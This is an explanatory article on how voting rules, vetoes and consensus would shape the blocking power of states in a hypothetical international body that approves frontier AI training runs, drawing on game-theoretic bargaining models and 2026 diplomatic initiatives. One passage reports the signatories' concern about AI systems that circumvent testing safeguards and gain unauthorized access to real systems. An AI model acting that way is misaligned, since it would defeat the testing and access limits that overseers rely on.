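# Voting rules and blocking power in bodies that authorize frontier AI development

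## What the vote decides, and where proposals stand in 2026

Frontier AI development means building the most capable AI models. A small number of companies do this through training runs, which are computations that keep thousands of specialized chips busy for weeks or months. Some researchers want the largest runs to require international permission. An *authorizing body* is an international organization whose approval a state or company needs before a large training run or project, and the *applicant* is the state, company or group of states that asks for it. No such body exists, but if states created one, its voting rule would determine which members have to agree to a project, which members can block it, and for how long.

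### Why states might want a vote

The case for an authorizing body starts from what states might do without one. A government that sees a foreign project closing in on a far more capable AI system has reason to fear for its security. It could hack the developer, sabotage a data center's power supply or, in the extreme, bomb the site. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, builds a theory of deterrence on this threat. The theory, called mutual assured AI malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, holds that any state bidding for sole dominance in AI must expect its rivals to wreck the project, which should deter states from trying.

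One objection is that progress inside a data center is hard for rivals to judge from outside, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. States have also never agreed on the point at which a training run becomes a bid for dominance. A government that has to guess may strike a harmless project or wait too long to strike a dangerous one, and developers cannot tell in advance which projects will provoke an attack.

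A vote might serve the same purpose with less danger. A *rival* is a state that fears the applicant's project and can disrupt it. If the rival can stop or delay the project inside the body, it has less reason to do so with malware, and the applicant learns whether it can build without interference before it spends the money. Neither side has to accept this bargain, and each will compare it with its *outside option*, which is what it can get by acting without the body. A rival's outside option is sabotage, and an applicant's is going ahead alone.

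*Blocking power*, a member's ability to prevent an approval alone or with others, therefore matters a great deal. A rival with too little of it will lose votes it cares about and go back to threats, while one with too much can block a legitimate project until it gets something in return, perhaps a trade concession unrelated to AI. An applicant who expects this will probably stay out of the body.

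### What members would vote on

The most obvious decision to put to a vote is whether to approve a single training run. The applicant would first declare how much computation it plans to use, where, and with what safeguards.

Members would also have to decide who needs to apply. Most proposals for regulating frontier AI use a *FLOP threshold*, an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers learn to get more out of the same computation, so a fixed threshold lets through stronger models every year. Members who can block changes to the threshold can therefore loosen the regime without passing a new rule.

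Members might also vote to send inspectors into a data center or demand a company's records if some of them suspect that a state is hiding a training run. Finally, they might vote to stop an approved run after an accident or a breach of the conditions of its approval.

Members who vote against an approval are trying to keep a project from starting, while members who vote against a stop order are trying to keep it running. A rule that makes blocking easy therefore protects the applicant's rivals before the project starts and the applicant afterwards. For example, if the United States could block decisions alone, it could block any order to halt an American project. A body might reasonably want one rule for approvals and another for inspections and stop orders.

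Some proposals would not require developers to get permission. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, a column in The Indian Express, calls for states to make a few duties binding from the outset, including advance notice of large training runs and independent testing before deployment for models above an agreed compute threshold. A developer that gives notice does not have to wait for an answer, so these duties need no vote on individual projects. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, goes further in his *Statement* (2026), calling on every country to license AI systems both before development and before release. But each government would issue its own licenses, and rival governments would have no say in them.

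### The terms of the comparison

Under *consensus*, a decision passes if no member formally objects. A member that dislikes a proposal can stay silent and let it through. *Unanimity* is stricter, because every member has to vote yes.

A *qualified majority* is a required share of votes higher than one half, sometimes with a second condition, such as that the members in favor represent a certain share of the population. The *quota* is the number or share of votes that a proposal needs. A *blocking minority* is the smallest group whose opposition keeps a proposal below the quota. For example, with seven equal votes and a quota of two thirds, a proposal needs five votes, so any three members can block it.

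*Weighted voting* gives members unequal numbers of votes, which the founders may base on money paid in, population, computing power or some other measure. A *veto* is a right, written into the rules, that lets one member block a decision alone. Weighted votes can give a member the same power without that right. If a proposal needs 70 votes out of 100, a member with 31 can block it alone.

The *default outcome* is what happens to an application if the body fails to decide. If the default is refusal, a member can stop a project just by preventing a decision, but if the default is approval, it must gather enough votes to reject the project. A *hold* is an objection that suspends an application without finally rejecting it.

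### An example council

Voting rules are easier to compare when each is applied to the same case. In this hypothetical one, a council of seven members has to decide on an application for a project led by the United States. The members' weights and positions are invented. The weights add up to 100 and are not based on any real measure of money, population or computing power.

| Member | Votes | Position on the application |
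|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | For |
| China | 20 | Against |
| European Union | 15 | For |
| Japan | 8 | For |
| United Kingdom | 7 | For |
| India | 6 | Abstains |
| Russia | 4 | Against |

Four members vote for the project, two vote against it, and one abstains. By weight, the vote is 70 for and 24 against, with 6 abstaining.

India's abstention could block the project, depending on how the treaty counts abstentions. Suppose each member has one vote and the quota is two thirds. If the quota applies to all seven members, four votes in favor are only 57 percent and the application fails. If it applies only to members who vote yes or no, four out of six is exactly two thirds and the application passes. With the invented weights and the same quota, the application passes either way, with 70 percent of all votes and about 74 percent of votes cast.

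China is the main rival in this example, but Russia, which holds only 4 votes, has intelligence services with long experience of cyberattacks abroad. A rule that allocates votes by economic size may give almost no say in decisions to a country capable of sabotaging the project.

### Where proposals stand in late 2026

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the year's most prominent government initiative on September 21, 2026, a joint statement that the Finnish president's office published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to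 consider a new body, building on existing mechanisms, that could write standards, make verification possible and call governments together once AI systems pass certain levels of capability.

Such a meeting would fall well short of an authorizing body, because a state invited to it would still need no one's permission to continue its project. The signatories don't say what states would do at the meeting or how they would decide it, and they name no voting rule. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the statement also creates no agency or mandatory global testing regime and specifies no technical thresholds, so governments would have to negotiate all of this.

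The signatories also had a different danger in mind from the one behind the theory of deterrence, which is a state's fear that a rival will dominate it. They were worried about accidents and loss of control, and wrote about AI systems that circumvent testing safeguards and gain unauthorized access to real systems. Experts can advise on whether a project has adequate safeguards, and members may come to agree. Fear of domination is harder to resolve, because a project that works exactly as its builders intend may alarm a rival more than one that fails. A body that states design to prevent accidents and loss of control could therefore have the wrong voting rule for disputes over dominance.

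The United States, China, Britain, France and India did not sign the text. Of the seven members of the example council, only the European Union is represented among the signatories, by the president of the Commission. Most governments that might apply for approval, or might want to block it, have not signed.

The sponsors have not settled on a forum for the institution either. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, relaying Politico, Stubb would personally prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but he is keeping other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of the UN label. Støre would like the G7 and the G20 to take it up as well. The forum chosen would bring its own voting tradition. Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, five states hold vetoes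 in the Security Council, and the G7 and G20 work by consensus. The question may be moot for now because, according to the Future of Life Institute, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week.

The UN has two AI bodies, neither of which licenses anything. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with academics and civil society (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). The Dialogue first met on July 6 and 7 in Geneva, where the Panel released a preliminary report.

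The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, was divided even over supporting these two bodies. In late November it approved a Russian draft resolution on their work by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, gives 42 abstentions in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). The United States and the European Union had raised objections. China, India and Brazil voted in favor, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), which cites Russia's TASS news agency. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

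The draft would not create an authorizing body and excludes military uses of AI, but the vote on it shows how the voting rule can decide the outcome. A General Assembly committee decides by a simple majority of those who vote yes or no, so the draft passed with 79 of 136 votes, or 58 percent. Whichever count of abstentions is used, fewer than half of the delegations that took part supported the text. Under a two-thirds rule it would have failed by a dozen votes, and under consensus any one of the 57 opponents could have stopped it. India voted with China and Russia, which is a reason for caution about the example council's invented lineup, where India abstains on an American project.

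Talks between the two leading AI powers have moved faster, on a narrower agenda. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official wording. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In both versions, its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither contains a voting rule.

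On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted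 remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, over Chinese objections. A promise to exchange views does not stop the US from acting alone to slow a competitor.

A dialogue between two equal governments could hardly have a majority rule, because either both have to agree or one can act over the other's objection. If the United States and China ever turned their dialogue into a system of approvals, requiring both to agree would give each a veto over the other's projects.

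China has meanwhile founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In Shanghai on July 16, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement to establish it. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on July 31. EconoTimes's *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that the organization had 38 founding members by November and that China was the first of them to approve the agreement. Kazakhstan also signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement, so at least one government does not treat the two initiatives as mutually exclusive.

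Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists the organization's aims as international cooperation and global governance that keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, but gives no voting rule. The agreement quite possibly contains one, since agreements that found intergovernmental organizations normally set out how members vote. EconoTimes reports that the organization's practical focus is on partnerships and building capacity in the Global South. A voting rule for that kind of work would be weak evidence of how the same members would vote on an American training run.

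One voting rule did come up in the autumn debate, in an IPS Journal commentary by a former OECD official. She argues that a new AI institution would need an independent technical body, and offers as a model the one that serves the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. That body prepares assessments of individual countries, and members approve them by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block its own report. The rule would suit inspections and stop orders, where the state hosting the project is the most likely objector. It would not help with approvals, because an applicant would not want to block its own application and a rival could still block it.

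Voting rules designed for AI projects come from researchers outside government, mainly the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted treaties to restrict AI development, and Forethought, which has proposed weighted votes.

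## How much blocking power a rival needs before it drops its threats

A voting rule that gets a rival to drop its threats would have to leave both the rival and the applicant at least as well off as their outside options. One can use a small bargaining model to calculate how much blocking power meets this condition.

### The model

An applicant wants to carry out a training run worth V = 100 to it. The run would harm a rival by L = 60 through lost security and influence. All the numbers in the model are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much a frontier training run benefits one government or harms another.

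Without an authorizing body, the rival can accept its loss of 60 or try to sabotage the run. Sabotage succeeds with probability s, in which case the applicant doesn't get its 100 and the rival avoids its loss. Whether or not it succeeds, the attempt reduces the rival's payoff by c = 20, which includes the risk of retaliation, and the applicant's by d = 10 through damage. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a more complex version of this threat and says it is not advocating attacks.

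An attack avoids the loss L with probability s, so it saves the rival sL on average. The threat is therefore credible only when sL exceeds c. With these numbers, s must exceed one third.

Inside the body, the rival can let the run through in return for concessions, such as safety conditions, access to the finished model, or something unrelated like looser export controls. If we assume for now that concessions worth T to the rival reduce the applicant's payoff by exactly T, a deal leaves the applicant with 100 − T and the rival with −60 + T.

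If the threat is credible, the rival prefers a deal to sabotage when T is more than sL − c, its average gain from an attack. The applicant prefers a deal when T is less than sV + d, its average loss from an attack. Any T between these amounts leaves both better off than they would be outside the body.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives a well-known version of this reasoning. Two states have to divide $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with even odds of winning. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. Because fighting is costly, both sides nearly always prefer some deal to fighting. Fearon's explanations for why states sometimes fail to reach such a deal are also the main reasons to doubt that a good voting rule would be enough to prevent sabotage.

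### Three cases

The result depends heavily on s, the rival's chance of stopping the run by force.

| | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's average outcome outside the body | −60 (no attack) | −50 | −26 |
| Applicant's average outcome outside the body | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Concessions both sides would accept | None | 10 to 60 | 34 to 100 |
| Applicant's response to a full veto | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

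At s = 0.5, the rival would attack. The attempt would reduce its payoff by 20, and it would lose another 60 half the time, for an average of −50. The applicant would gain 100 half the time and always lose 10 to damage, for an average of 40. Both prefer the body if T is between 10 and 60.

A full veto pushes T out of that range. If the rival can stop the run alone and the applicant obeys, both get nothing unless they agree. A deal produces a net gain of 40, the applicant's gain of 100 minus the rival's loss of 60. If they split this evenly, each ends up with 20, which requires the applicant to make concessions worth 80. The applicant could get 40 by leaving the body and risking sabotage, so it leaves.

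At s = 0.9, the applicant expects to gain nothing by going ahead alone, while the rival still expects to lose 26, mostly from carrying out the attack. The range for T is 34 to 100. The same full veto at the same price of 80 now suits both sides. With these numbers, the applicant accepts a full veto once s reaches 0.7.

At s = 0.2, an attack would save the rival only 12 on average and make it lose 20, so its threat is not credible. The applicant expects to get its full 100 outside the body and concedes nothing. A formal veto would not change this if the applicant could ignore the body without penalty.

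The even split is an assumption, and it leaves out the other members. *Voting and vetoing* (1996), a game-theoretic study of committees in which some members have vetoes, found that members without one earn nothing in any equilibrium. An equilibrium is an outcome in which no member can do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose China had a veto in the example council. The United States would in effect have one too, because no one could make it build. By this logic the two would share the gains, and Japan, Britain and India would get nothing, even if the run put them at risk too.

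### From concessions to votes

Many voting rules give a rival something between no say and a veto. Under a two-thirds rule with equal votes, a member of the example council needs two allies to block, and it may not find them. Let b be the probability that the run fails to win approval if the rival opposes it and the two sides make no deal. A full veto means b = 1, and a vote that never makes a difference means b = 0.

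The rival's bargaining power then grows in proportion to b. Without a deal, the applicant expects 100 × (1 − b) and the rival expects −60 × (1 − b). If they again split the gains from a deal evenly, the concessions are T = 80b. At s = 0.5, both sides accept the body if b is between 12.5 and 75 percent. At s = 0.9, b must be at least 43 percent.

Setting b equal to s works in both cases. A rival that could stop the run half the time by sabotage gets a vote that stops it half the time. That vote is worth 40 in concessions, which is inside the range of 10 to 60. At s = 0.9, the same rule gives 72, which is also inside the range for that case. As a rule of thumb, a rival's blocking power should match its power to stop the project without a vote, provided that its threat is credible.

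In the example council, Russia has 4 percent of the votes, which could leave it far short of the blocking power it would need before dropping its threats (its s). Japan has 8 percent and might never consider sabotage.

Matching b to s rewards states for being dangerous. If a higher s brings more concessions, a government has a reason to spend money on breaking into data centers, and the applicant has a reason to spend more on defending them. If b equals s, raising s from 0.5 to 0.6 would be worth another 8 to the rival. The founders could avoid this by fixing blocking power in the treaty and refusing to revise it, but it would then gradually stop matching the threats that justified it. The model can't show which problem is worse.

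### An applicant that can act without the body

In the UN Security Council, some members can block decisions and others can act without permission. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, modeled it as a bargaining game between a superpower and other states that have conflicting interests and veto power. The superpower's ability to act outside the Council, alone or with an ally, helps it win agreements that other members would otherwise veto, though these agreements usually fall short of what it wants most.

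A hypothetical example illustrates both results. Suppose members are deciding how forceful an intervention should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. A veto holder wants 0, which is also the status quo, and the superpower wants 100. If the superpower can't act outside the body, the veto holder blocks everything. Now suppose the superpower can intervene alone at 100, but acting alone is as bad for it as giving up 30 points on the scale. It will then accept any resolution above 70. The veto holder will accept anything below 100, because otherwise the superpower will intervene alone at 100. They settle somewhere between 70 and 100.

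In the model of the training run, the equivalent is a penalty for defying the body, perhaps sanctions or lost access to chips. If the penalty is 20, an applicant facing s = 0.5 expects only 20 outside the body, so it will barely accept a full veto. Even when s = 0.2 and the threat of sabotage is empty, it will make concessions worth up to 20 to stay inside.

How much blocking power an applicant will tolerate depends on how likely sabotage is to succeed and how much the applicant would lose by leaving the body. Chips that run only with the body's approval would greatly increase that loss, and would also let a rival with a veto extract more from the applicant.

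Voeten models military intervention, where a veto holder usually cannot easily stop the superpower by force. A rival that can hack a data center is in a stronger position, so his result probably overstates how much an AI applicant could gain by threatening to go ahead alone.

### When neither side knows the other's strength

So far we have assumed that both sides know s and c. In practice, the rival knows what its hackers can do, the applicant knows how well it has protected its data centers, and each has to guess what the other knows. Voeten found that, under some conditions, uncertainty about whether the outside option is credible can lead to unilateral action that all the actors would have preferred to avoid.

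Suppose the rival believes s is 0.9 and the applicant, confident in its security, believes it is 0.2. The rival wants concessions worth at least 34. The applicant expects an attack but expects it to fail, so it values going ahead alone at 70 and will concede at most 30. They make no deal, although they would have made one if they had agreed on any value of s above one third.

Uncertainty about the rival's costs causes a similar problem. At s = 0.5, a rival with c = 20 will settle for 10, but one with c = 5 needs 25. If the applicant offers 25, either rival accepts and the applicant keeps 75. If it offers 10, it keeps 90 when c = 20 but only 40 on average when c = 5. The applicant therefore does better on average with the low offer if it thinks the chance that c = 5 is below 30 percent. A sensible applicant may knowingly run a risk of sabotage of almost 30 percent.

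Talking beforehand doesn't fix this, because a cautious rival also gains by claiming to be bold. Fearon proved a version of the point for a game in which one state makes a single demand and the other has private costs of war: letting the second state make announcements first doesn't change the demand or the risk of war. (The proof covers cases where the first state doesn't randomize its demands.)

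Proof of strength is more persuasive than talk, but giving that proof can destroy the strength. Fearon's example is Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese leaders who said their forces were good, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. The problem is probably worse for cyberattacks. If a government demonstrates that it can get into a data center, the operator will look for the way in and close it.

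The approval process could also raise s, because the body would presumably require applicants to declare where their runs will take place, and this would give the rival a list of targets. In the model, a rise in s from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the minimum the rival will accept from 10 to 34. Applicants who foresee this will want to keep their declarations vague, which makes it harder for members to judge the project.

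A general result lies behind these examples. Compte and Jehiel (2009), in *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design*, studied bargaining without outside subsidies over gains of a known size, where each party privately knows its own outside option and can always insist on getting at least that much. They found that some inefficiency is inevitable, even if the parties' outside options are correlated. This suggests that no voting rule would make every worthwhile deal happen, though the value of a training run, unlike the gains in their setting, is also uncertain.

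*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that whether war breaks out in a particular case is partly a matter of chance. If so, a voting rule could at most lower the odds of sabotage.

### Concessions that lose value on the way

The assumption that T costs the applicant exactly what it gives the rival is optimistic. A safety condition might cost the applicant months of delay and reassure the rival only a little. Suppose the rival gets half the value of what the applicant gives up. The rival needs at least 60 to lift a full veto, which would cost the applicant 120, more than the run is worth. The veto then blocks a run that is worth more to the applicant than it costs the rival.

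Fearon was not very worried about this sort of problem because, he argued, most international disputes have many dimensions, and states can pay each other or link one issue to another. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. But he also observed that the rise of nationalism made trading territory harder because of the domestic political consequences. A government might find it equally hard to tell its public that it had accepted money to let a rival build a dangerous AI system.

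Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a bargain can exist even if the sides can't divide what they are fighting over. They can draw lots with the same odds as in a fight and avoid the losses from fighting. In the model at s = 0.5, a coin toss over whether the run goes ahead would give the applicant 50 on average and the rival −30, while sabotage would give them 40 and −50. Both prefer the coin toss, and neither has to make concessions.

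A vote whose outcome nobody can predict works much like a coin toss, so the range for blocking power b can be recalculated assuming no concessions. At s = 0.5, both sides prefer the body if b is between 17 and 60 percent. At s = 0.9, b has to be at least 57 percent. The ranges are narrower than before, so the founders have less room for error, but b still has to rise with s.

Powell argued that the difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result. An applicant that loses the vote can still start the run, and a rival that loses can still attack. Fearon had treated indivisible issues as a separate, though less compelling, explanation for war. Powell treated them as a case of the *commitment problem*, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting fails because at least one of them would have reason to break it later.

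### When the threat fades

The commitment problem is more serious when the balance of power is changing, as it may during an AI project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that deterrence by sabotage stays stable only if states can see into each other's projects and have good means of sabotaging them. Both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. A single project can also get harder to stop as it goes on, because destroying a data center no longer undoes the training run once the applicant has copies of the finished model in several places.

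Suppose s is 0.5 when the run begins and falls to 0.2 halfway through. If the rival attacks at the start, it expects −50. If it waits, its threat stops being credible, the applicant has no more reason to concede anything, and the rival ends up at −60. The applicant might promise later concessions, but the rival has no reason to believe it. The rival must therefore receive concessions worth at least 10 while its threat is still credible. If the applicant can deliver only 5 in time, the rival attacks, even though the applicant would have conceded up to 60 to prevent this.

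Fearon explained preventive war in the same way. A declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and it may do so even if it does not expect the rival to attack. His example is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

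Powell worked out how large the shift has to be. Two states divide a benefit of fixed size in each period, and either can fight to lock in an expected share of the future, which destroys part of it. To prevent an attack, the rising state can offer the whole of today's benefit, plus whatever part of the future it couldn't take back by force once it was stronger. If this adds up to less than the declining state can lock in by fighting now, the declining state fights. In his notation, this happens when

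δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining states can each secure by force, and B is the total value of all present and future benefits. δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the states care about the future. The left side is the size of the shift in power. The right side is what remains after each state receives what it could secure by force.

In a simple version, the rising state's chance of winning a war goes up once and then stays constant. If both states are very patient, the declining state attacks when the rise in that chance, multiplied by the share of the benefits that survives a war, exceeds the share that war destroys. A rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough if war destroys 10 percent of the benefits, and a little over 5 points is enough if it destroys 5 percent. Sabotage normally destroys much less than war, so fairly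 small shifts in s might be dangerous, although the exact figures don't carry over to attacks that only delay a project.

For an authorizing body, this makes the timing of votes important. A rival probably has the most leverage before training starts, when the applicant has the most to lose, so a vote then can win it concessions. Later votes would be worth less, because an applicant that no longer fears sabotage can walk out unless it would lose a lot by leaving. A permanent treaty right to block doesn't help the rival much if the applicant can withdraw.

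Some concessions create their own commitment problem, because the rival could use them to demand more later. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad. According to Fearon, a main reason was that the Finns didn't trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and war followed. Access to an advanced model or the techniques behind it could be such a concession, since it would help the rival build its own systems and strengthen its position in the next negotiation. Safety conditions or money would be easier to concede.

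### When blocking is the right result

In all these cases, the applicant gains more from the run than the rival loses. If L is instead 150, the rival would need concessions worth at least 150 to drop a veto, but the applicant won't give up more than 100, so the run doesn't happen. On these numbers, that is the right outcome, because the run would do more harm than good.

The applicant may not accept the veto, though. At s = 0.5, it still expects to gain 40 from going ahead alone. The rival expects −95, because it spends 20 on the attack and loses 150 half the time. Both would be better off if the rival paid the applicant between 40 and 95 not to build. At s = 0.9, the applicant expects to gain nothing from going ahead, so it can accept the veto without compensation.

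Outsiders can't easily tell a justified veto from hostage-taking, because only the rival knows L, and the rival has every reason to exaggerate it. The comparison also counts only the applicant and the rival. If a run risks catastrophe for everyone, other countries' losses should count too, and a project that passes the two-party test might fail once they are included.

More information can also make conflict more likely. Powell pointed to Britain in the 1930s, whose leaders at first kept making concessions partly because they were uncertain about Hitler's aims. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became increasingly confident that they faced an adversary they weren't willing to satisfy. Inspections might have the same effect on a rival that has been giving an applicant the benefit of the doubt.

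### Would states stick to an agreement?

The bargaining model covers a decision about one run. In an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) use a simple game to test whether two blocs would keep to a wider agreement on AI development. The agreement would rely on their proposed technology, which would fit AI chips with a processor that can make verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do.

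Each bloc can keep to the agreement or covertly break it to get ahead. Once the other side detects a violation, both abandon the agreement and race. Keeping to the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, and winning the race is worth W. With probability r, the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. Losing the race also counts as 0. The bloc that cheats first wins with probability q, provided that there is no catastrophe. Cheating doesn't pay if

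W × (1 − r) × q < 1.

Aarne and Petrie assume W is at most 1.5 and r is at least 10 percent. The agreement is then stable if q is below 0.74, so a bloc would need odds of about three to one before cheating made sense. They think verification could probably detect violations fast enough to keep q below this level, because a bloc caught cheating early has little time to build a lead.

The value of r comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. Aarne and Petrie assume that the risk would be higher without coordination. W is a judgment about how much governments want dominance, and the result is sensitive to it. If W is 2, the limit on q drops to 0.56, not far above an even race. With W still at 2, a catastrophe risk of r = 33 percent brings the limit back to about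 0.75.

The paper incorrectly states that the agreement is stable at any q once r exceeds 1/W. The inequality above gives a threshold of 1 − 1/W. Both formulas give the same threshold when W is 2, but when W is 4, the paper's formula gives a 25 percent risk of catastrophe and the correct one gives 75 percent.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge a more substantial weakness, which is that they treat defeat by a rival state as being as bad as nuclear war or the loss of control to AI. Most governments would prefer defeat to either. If defeat were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit on q would fall from 0.74 to 0.61. A state that expected defeat to be tolerable would also fear cheating less.

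Aarne and Petrie also argue that a bloc with an 80 percent chance of winning might still join the agreement. That is true for some plausible values but not for their main example, where racing would be worth 1.08 to the leader and the agreement only 1. The leader would join if r were above about 17 percent, or if the lagging bloc made concessions worth a little more than 0.08, an option they mention. In the bargaining model, the applicant compensates its rival for putting up with the project, whereas here the lagging bloc compensates the leader for accepting limits, perhaps by giving it more votes than its rivals.

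## Consensus, where every member can block

In the bargaining model, only the rival had a veto. Under consensus, every member can block a project, including members that have little to fear from it and no way to disrupt it.

### How a text passes

In a meeting, the chair presents a draft decision and declares it adopted if nobody objects. Between meetings, diplomats often use a written version called a silence procedure, in which the chair sends the draft to all members and it becomes a decision if nobody objects by a deadline. If one member objects, the text goes back to negotiation or is abandoned. UN sanctions committees work similarly, although a member there can also place a hold.

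The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member governments coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, also decides by consensus. A US Commerce Department rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Understandings Reached* refers to a decision the group made in December 2009 under its "silent approval procedures".

A government that votes yes under unanimity endorses the proposal and may have to defend that endorsement at home, but staying silent under consensus is not an endorsement. A Chinese government that could never vote for an American AI project might conceivably stay silent about one.

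An abstention has no effect under consensus, but it blocks a decision under strict unanimity. Some organizations soften the strict rule. In the Council of the European Union, an abstention doesn't prevent a decision that requires unanimity. In the OECD, the decision goes ahead but does not bind the abstaining member. The OECD rule would be a poor one for approving AI projects, because an applicant most wants its rivals to commit to leaving the project alone, and a rival that abstained would not have made that commitment.

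A government may also stay silent because it wasn't paying attention. Under the World Trade Organization's definition, consensus exists if no member present at the meeting formally objects, so a delegation that stays away loses its chance to block. A government with few AI specialists might let through an application it would have opposed, or object just to get more time to read it.

### Why states began with unanimity

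Early international organizations generally required unanimity because governments held that nobody could impose a decision on a sovereign state. The technical unions, which states founded from the 1860s onward to run services such as cross-border telegraphy and mail, began to use majority voting because unanimity was impractical for the routine changes they had to make. Their powers were also narrow, so losing a vote did a government little harm, and their delegates were often technical experts, who accepted defeat more readily than diplomats.

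An authorizing body would partly resemble both technical and security organizations, since it would judge technical safeguards as well as threats to national security. Governments have been much less willing to be outvoted on security than on technical matters. NATO, for example, still decides by consensus.

### The case for consensus when nobody can enforce a decision

A government that loses a vote can ignore the result. Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, asked which voting rule works best if no outside authority can make the losers comply. They set out the model in detail in a 2003 working paper of the same title.

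An organization has N members that repeatedly decide whether to take a joint action, which works only if all of them take part. If the action works, each member gains B. Taking part costs a supporter θL, which is less than B, and an opponent θH, which is more than B. Only the member knows which cost it faces. Before the voting starts, no member knows whether it will support or oppose future actions.

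If an outside authority could enforce decisions, the best rule would be to act whenever the supporters' total gain exceeds the opponents' total loss. That requires a quota of

q* = N × (θH − B) / (θH − θL), rounded up.

Suppose an action brings each of seven members a benefit of 1, but does harm of 0.4 to each supporter and 2 to each opponent. Each supporter then has a net gain of 0.6, and each opponent has a net loss of 1. With five supporters, the total gain is 3 and the total loss is 2, so the action is worthwhile. With four, the gain is 2.4 and the loss is 3, so it is not. The best quota is therefore five out of seven.

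Without enforcement, an opponent that has lost the vote can save itself 1 by refusing to take part. It complies only if it expects to lose more from the collapse of cooperation afterward. The condition is

θH − B ≤ U × δ / (1 − δ),

where U is the average value of one future decision to a member, and δ, as in Powell's model, is the weight that members give to the future, here to the next decision relative to the current one. If each member has an independent 70 percent chance of supporting any given action, U is about 0.19 under the five-vote rule, and δ has to be at least 0.84. Below that, the losers walk away and majority voting collapses. Unanimity survives at any δ because it never asks a member to act against its own interest. But it is worth only about 0.05 per decision, roughly a quarter as much, because all seven members rarely agree.

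Maggi and Morelli showed that compromising on a quota of six never helps. The one remaining opponent would still save 1 by defecting, and the organization would be worth less to that member because fewer actions would pass. The best rule that members will obey is therefore either q* or unanimity.

δ is lower when decisions are less frequent. If governments discount the future by 5 percent a year, a body that decides once a year has a δ of 0.95, and the five-vote rule holds. If it decides once every five years, δ falls to about 0.77 and only unanimity works. Higher stakes raise the required δ. If an opponent would lose 3 instead of 1 from an unusually important decision, and the average value of future decisions stays the same, δ must be at least 0.94. In such cases, the best arrangement under the model is often unanimity for sensitive issues and majority voting for technical ones.

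Majority voting is also easier to sustain when members usually want the same things, because membership is then worth more to them. All of this suggests that a body approving frontier AI projects would have trouble with majority voting. It might receive only a few large applications a year, each could affect the balance of power, and the United States and China would often disagree.

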